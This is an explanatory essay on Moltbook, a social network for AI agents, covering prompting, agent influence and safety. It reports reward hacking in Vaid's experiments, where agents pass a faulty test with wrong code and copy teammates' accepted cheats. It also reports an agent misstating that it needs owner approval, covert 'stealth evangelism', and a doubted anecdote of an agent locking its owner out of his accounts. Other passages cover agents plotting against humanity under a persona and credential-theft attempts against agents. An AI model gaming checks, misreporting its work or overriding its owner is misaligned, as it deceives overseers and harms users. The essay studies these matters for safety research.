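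rk's claim and Alexander's suspicion can both be true. An owner can ask for a religion, go to bed, and wake up to a theology that nobody dictated. The post on X says who was asleep but not what the agent's instructions were. The likeliest account, given how OpenClaw works, is that rk supplied some of the direction and the agent wrote most of the text, but only the agent's files and logs could confirm it.

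### What owners asked for

Alexander thought the religions and manifestos would be interesting AI behaviour if most owners had written something like "Go on Moltbook and have a good time", whereas agents told to "Start a religion" were carrying out orders. He searched Twitter for people discussing their prompts and found three examples, plus an agent that talked about its prompt instead of following it. Most of the four prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". He noted that this was a very small sample, and that people with more specific prompts might be less willing to share them. He guessed that a typical agent had been told something like "write something interesting".

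One owner said he had told his agent, samaltman, to "save the environment", and that it had spammed the site and locked him out of his accounts until a friend unplugged the computer. Alexander didn't believe it, because no other OpenClaw agent had shown nearly that much ability. Mowshowitz guessed that it had started as a joke and got out of hand.

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues published better evidence in September 2026, in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. They collected 13.5 million posts and comments from the site's first four and a half months. Of the 38,199 accounts that were old and active enough to test, they selected the 30,076 (79%) that ran on a regular schedule, allowing for a few unusual gaps. The sample and cut-off differ from Ning Li's, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much the share of "autonomous" agents depends on the measure.

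The study was mainly about semantic collapse, the gradual narrowing of what AI systems write. Lai and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between texts. Identical texts are 0 apart, and two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. Among accounts followed for eight weeks, the texts an agent wrote in a single week were on average 0.49 apart, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user's.

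Of the 2,612 agents observed for at least four weeks, 65% also became more repetitive over time, though only 45% moved closer to what other agents were writing. But 3,818 of the 30,076 agents (12.7%) ranked in the top fifth both for varied output and for differing from their peers.

To find out why, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. About 53% had given their agent material of their own, 45% had given it a persona, and 72% had done at least one of these. Owners of more varied agents were more likely than other owners to judge them by originality (69% against 39%). They did not adjust their agents significantly more often, but when they did, they were much more likely to change the model settings, tools or sources of information (39% against 6%). One interviewee had fed his agent theology, an invented religion and slug biology, and advised others to "Feed it something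 that is not about AI". Another had talked about books with his agent, which he called giving it "a library card".

The researchers chose agents partly for being distinctive, and only 18.6% of the owners they invited to the survey gave usable answers, so the percentages don't describe owners in general. The interviews took place months after Alexander's essay. Moltbook doesn't record whether an owner drafted a post, so the researchers couldn't determine how many posts people wrote themselves.

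A post can hide the instruction behind it. One agent wrote philosophical posts about the gap between reasoning and physical action, and a reader of the site would have seen an AI reflecting on its limits. But its owner had told it to promote his project through what the agent called "stealth evangelism," which meant making other agents want to hire a human and mentioning the product only if one of them asked how. The agent told the researchers, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine."

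Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out, either. Another agent told the researchers that it could not post a reply without its owner's approval, but the owner said that no such step existed and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

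## Did the agents influence one another, and what does that suggest about groups of AIs?

Even if humans prompted the posts, the agents could still have learned from one another or worked together. Alexander took up this question in his follow-up essay, where he asked how the agents' posts connect to the rest of the world. He set aside whether the agents are conscious, which he thought people might never find out.

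### Real causes and real effects

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander proposed two tests for Moltbook posts. A post has real causes if it reflects something true of the agent outside Moltbook. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site, one can check whether the site exists and whether the agent complains more when the code has more bugs. A post has real effects if it changes what happens afterwards. If the agent can later choose between two jobs and avoids the one involving cryptocurrency, Alexander thinks "annoyed" is a natural description of it, whether or not it feels anything.

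Alexander illustrates the idea with someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. The player keeps asking what a real barbarian would do and doing it, until he has recruited a horde, pillaged the bank, overthrown the mayor and killed his opponents. By then it hardly matters whether he is still pretending. Similarly, if agents that claim to dread losing their memories go on to build a better memory program, it matters little whether the dread was real.

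Whether a post is accurate doesn't determine whether it has any effect. Somebody may lose money because of a false advertisement for a cryptocurrency, and an accurate complaint may change nothing.

Most of what Alexander found had no lasting effects. After three days he called the site "a graveyard of abandoned projects". Most projects had no supporter except the agent that started them, and a few had one or two others who said they would help. Some agents tried to create a market where AIs could hire people for small jobs, but nobody joined on either side. Agents noticed the spammers but never organised against them. In one exception, an agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one seems to have done the work and collected the money.

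An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike, which the organisers provisionally set for 1 March. The strikers would keep working for their owners but switch to open-source models for 24 hours, so companies that sell access to models would lose their business. Two other agents offered to join. Alexander wrote that even a small strike would move him towards calling Moltbook real in an interesting way.

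The agents' labor strike probably never took place. In *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, lambpetros mentions in passing that the agents had "staged a labor strike" before Meta bought the site, but gives no date or number of strikers, and there seems to be no other account of it. The site's traffic can't show whether it happened, because the redesigned heartbeat file halved posting at about the same time, and agents that changed models for a day could have kept posting as usual.

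Alexander's best example of influence was Eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for encrypted messages. It took from AI-Noon the Islamic distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off), wrote a post applying it to agents, and kept bringing it up. Alexander knew of no other agent that had made another's idea so central to its own outlook. Eudaemon_0 said it had learned more about *ikhlas* in a private conversation with AI-Noon. Alexander guessed that the two had used the messaging app built by Eudaemon_0's owner, and that the app always kept other agents' messages in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, AI-Noon influenced Eudaemon_0 only because of software that most agents lacked.

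### Were the agents' time horizons too short?

Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". He argued that the barbarian would be real if he could gather a horde, but the agents couldn't gather one. He attributed this to Claude Opus 4.5's four-hour time horizon, and asked how such agents could organise a strike a month ahead.

This explanation stretches the meaning of "time horizon". METR, the nonprofit that produces these estimates, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can keep working. It also says that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Adding a verse to a scripture at every heartbeat is therefore a short task, however many weeks an agent keeps doing it. Joining the strike required little more than a note in a memory file and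 a change of settings on the day. Persuading thousands of agents to join would have been much harder, and agents' limited time horizons may help explain why nobody managed it.

Alexander expected the site to become more real as AI time horizons grew, doubling every five months. Going from a four-hour horizon to a working month, about 167 hours, is a 42-fold increase and takes log₂(42) ≈ 5.4 doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take about 27 months, until the spring of 2028.

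Progress has been faster than that. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to METR's tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. At Alexander's rate, going from four hours to 40 would have taken about 17 months. It took 11, counting from December 2025, when METR published its Opus 4.5 figure, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. If the faster rate holds, by around the middle of 2027 models will be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month.

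Alexander noted that the figures come from programming tasks and that people dispute how far they apply to anything else. The November update somewhat supports this caveat. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

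The gap may be large even in technical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for comparable models were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Sustaining a movement on Moltbook is more like these messy jobs than a self-contained programming problem, so we can't infer much from the tenfold rise in time horizons about whether the site has become more real.

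### Looking for influence in the posts

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) looked for influence across the whole site in its first three and a half days, covering 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The median wait for a first comment was 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments got no reply. When one agent had replied to another, the second had also replied to the first in about 20% of cases, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Seven templates, copied word for word, made up 16% of everything written.

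By these figures, the agents reacted to posts more than they conversed with one another. But the data is very early, and about 97% of the posts appeared in its last day and a half, so agents that visited every few hours had little time to answer anyone. An agent can also read a comment and use it without replying, so a lack of replies doesn't prove a lack of influence.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence in what agents wrote next. Like Lai and colleagues, they measured how far apart posts were in meaning. To see whether agents learned from votes, they took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. They then calculated how the agent's next ten posts had moved:

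net progress = change in distance from the low-scoring posts − change in distance from the high-scoring posts

If the next posts are 0.02 further from the unpopular ones and 0.05 closer to the popular ones, net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. A positive number means the agent is writing more of what others liked. The actual results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

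Commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote later either. The researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the one it had commented on, and the result was much the same for random posts from that day. The site also developed no lasting leaders. Alexander had named Dominus, Pith and Eudaemon_0 as influencers after the first weekend, but the most influential agents in the network changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions about who was influential, the agents reached no consensus and relied on made-up references.

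The method measures average changes, so it could miss a rare case like Eudaemon_0's. The study also covers only the first few weeks. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 days and 3.1 million posts by about 179,000 agents, and concentrates on 42 submolts. Over that time, the average difference between the submolts' vocabularies rose by about a third. Posts became significantly more alike within 12 submolts and significantly more varied within eight.

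The researchers conclude that submolts became distinct by attracting and keeping similar agents, without those agents having to change. Agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks did not grow more alike, as they would be expected to if they were picking up the local way of talking. Newcomers already sounded like their submolt when they arrived. The similarity between a newcomer's first post and the posts around it averaged 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a submolt chosen at random. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, for an average of 3.7 weeks against 3.4.

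The evidence for attraction is weaker than the evidence against lasting adaptation. A new agent that copied a submolt's style from the feed in its first post would appear to have arrived with that style. The researchers checked the agents' public profiles, which explained only 5.6% of the variation in first-post similarity, but they could not see the owners' instructions. An owner's instruction to discuss cybersecurity in the cybersecurity submolt would also make an agent's first post resemble the others there.

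Individual words did spread. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, found that at least 521 agents in more than 80 submolts used "crustafarian". But the way words were used shifted about twice as much from week to week on Moltbook as on Reddit. Agents evidently repeated each other's words but settled on their meanings less than people do.

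None of these four studies covers the period after early May, so they can't show whether agents running on later models influence each other more. The study by Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, which covers the period up to about mid-June, found that fewer than half of the agents moved closer to what others were writing.

### Why did cheating spread so easily?

Experiments on agents at work gave a very different result. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, or passing an automated check by cheating. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Honest agents therefore failed the test or reported the task, while cheating agents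 wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed teammates' code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents were more likely to copy a cheat that had been accepted, but some cheated even without that example. In one experiment, adding a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that kept cheating in each network. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted", but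 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Public warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

Vaid's agents may have behaved differently from Moltbook's because they shared a task and could see what the system rewarded. Rewards alone can't explain the difference, because cheating spread without labels and Moltbook's agents ignored their votes. The shared task probably matters more, since an agent stuck on an impossible test can use a teammate's working code immediately but has little use for another agent's manifesto. Neither Vaid nor the Moltbook researchers tested this explanation by comparing agents with and without a common task.

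The studies also measured different things. Vaid recorded what agents did while the cheat was still in their input, while the Moltbook researchers looked for changes that lasted across many posts. Vaid's results suggest that this difference matters. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Agents may thus be easily influenced by what is in their input, but largely unaffected once it is gone. This fits Alexander's guess about Eudaemon_0, whose app would have kept *ikhlas* permanently in its input.

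The results also depended on the model. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the experiments don't show that other kinds of misconduct would spread as readily.

### Did the lobster persona defeat safety training?

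In some Moltbook posts, agents plotted against humanity, or seemed to. Alexander wondered whether the phrase "you are a lobster", a reference to OpenClaw's lobster theme, had come to switch off a model's safety training. He thought the pretend plotting would become real if the agents became more competent, unless they stopped role-playing at that point. If they didn't stop, safety training that worked in chat windows would have failed in a very different setting. He hoped AI companies would let the agents carry on, because he would rather see strange behavior while people could still easily shut the agents down.

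Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, thought the posts showed that the companies' methods had already failed, even though the models were not quite at human level. He considered a lobster persona and a social network for AIs to be changes of setting that were easy to foresee. He contrasted this failure with what Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had written on 22 January. Leike described tests in which one AI tries to lure another into misbehaving, for instance by threatening it with shutdown, and a third judges the result. He called the tests very imperfect but reported that simple changes to training were very effective. He wrote that one kind of misbehaviour that Anthropic tests for in agents had fallen to essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

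Some people replied that owners could be trolling, or could have told their agents to play villains. This is plausible, though *The Moltbook Illusion* offers only weak evidence for it. Such instructions would weaken Dai's case but not refute it, because safety training should also limit what a model does on request. How strict those limits should be depends on whether the agent is writing fiction or preparing to act.

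Another reply was that the lobster persona might have prompted the agents to act out *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's novel featuring uploaded lobster minds. Dai had anticipated the role-play objection and doubted that companies deliberately exempt role-played evil from their training and tests. But models routinely write villains' dialogue for novelists, and a hostile speech on a forum is closer to that than to the actions in Leike's tests. Proposals for private communication between agents also alarmed some observers, though Fortune (2026) argued that events on Moltbook gave no particular reason to fear a robot uprising.

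The same critic asked whether anyone had died, gone bankrupt or been sent to prison because of Moltbook, and nobody in the exchange named a case. Some of the content was still dangerous. *No Agent's Land*, a security study, classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, including attempts to steal login details and to get agents to install untrusted software. The study counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and people may have told agents to make many of them.

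Another suggestion was that the trouble came more from the group's structure than from any single agent. Vaid's experiments give this some support, because the same model under the same rule behaved well alone but badly after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Tests of one model at a time, like those Leike described, could miss this, and Vaid recommends letting models see other agents' graded work during safety tests. Claude Opus 5.5's record suggests that a model can keep to a rule even when its teammates cheat. But models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
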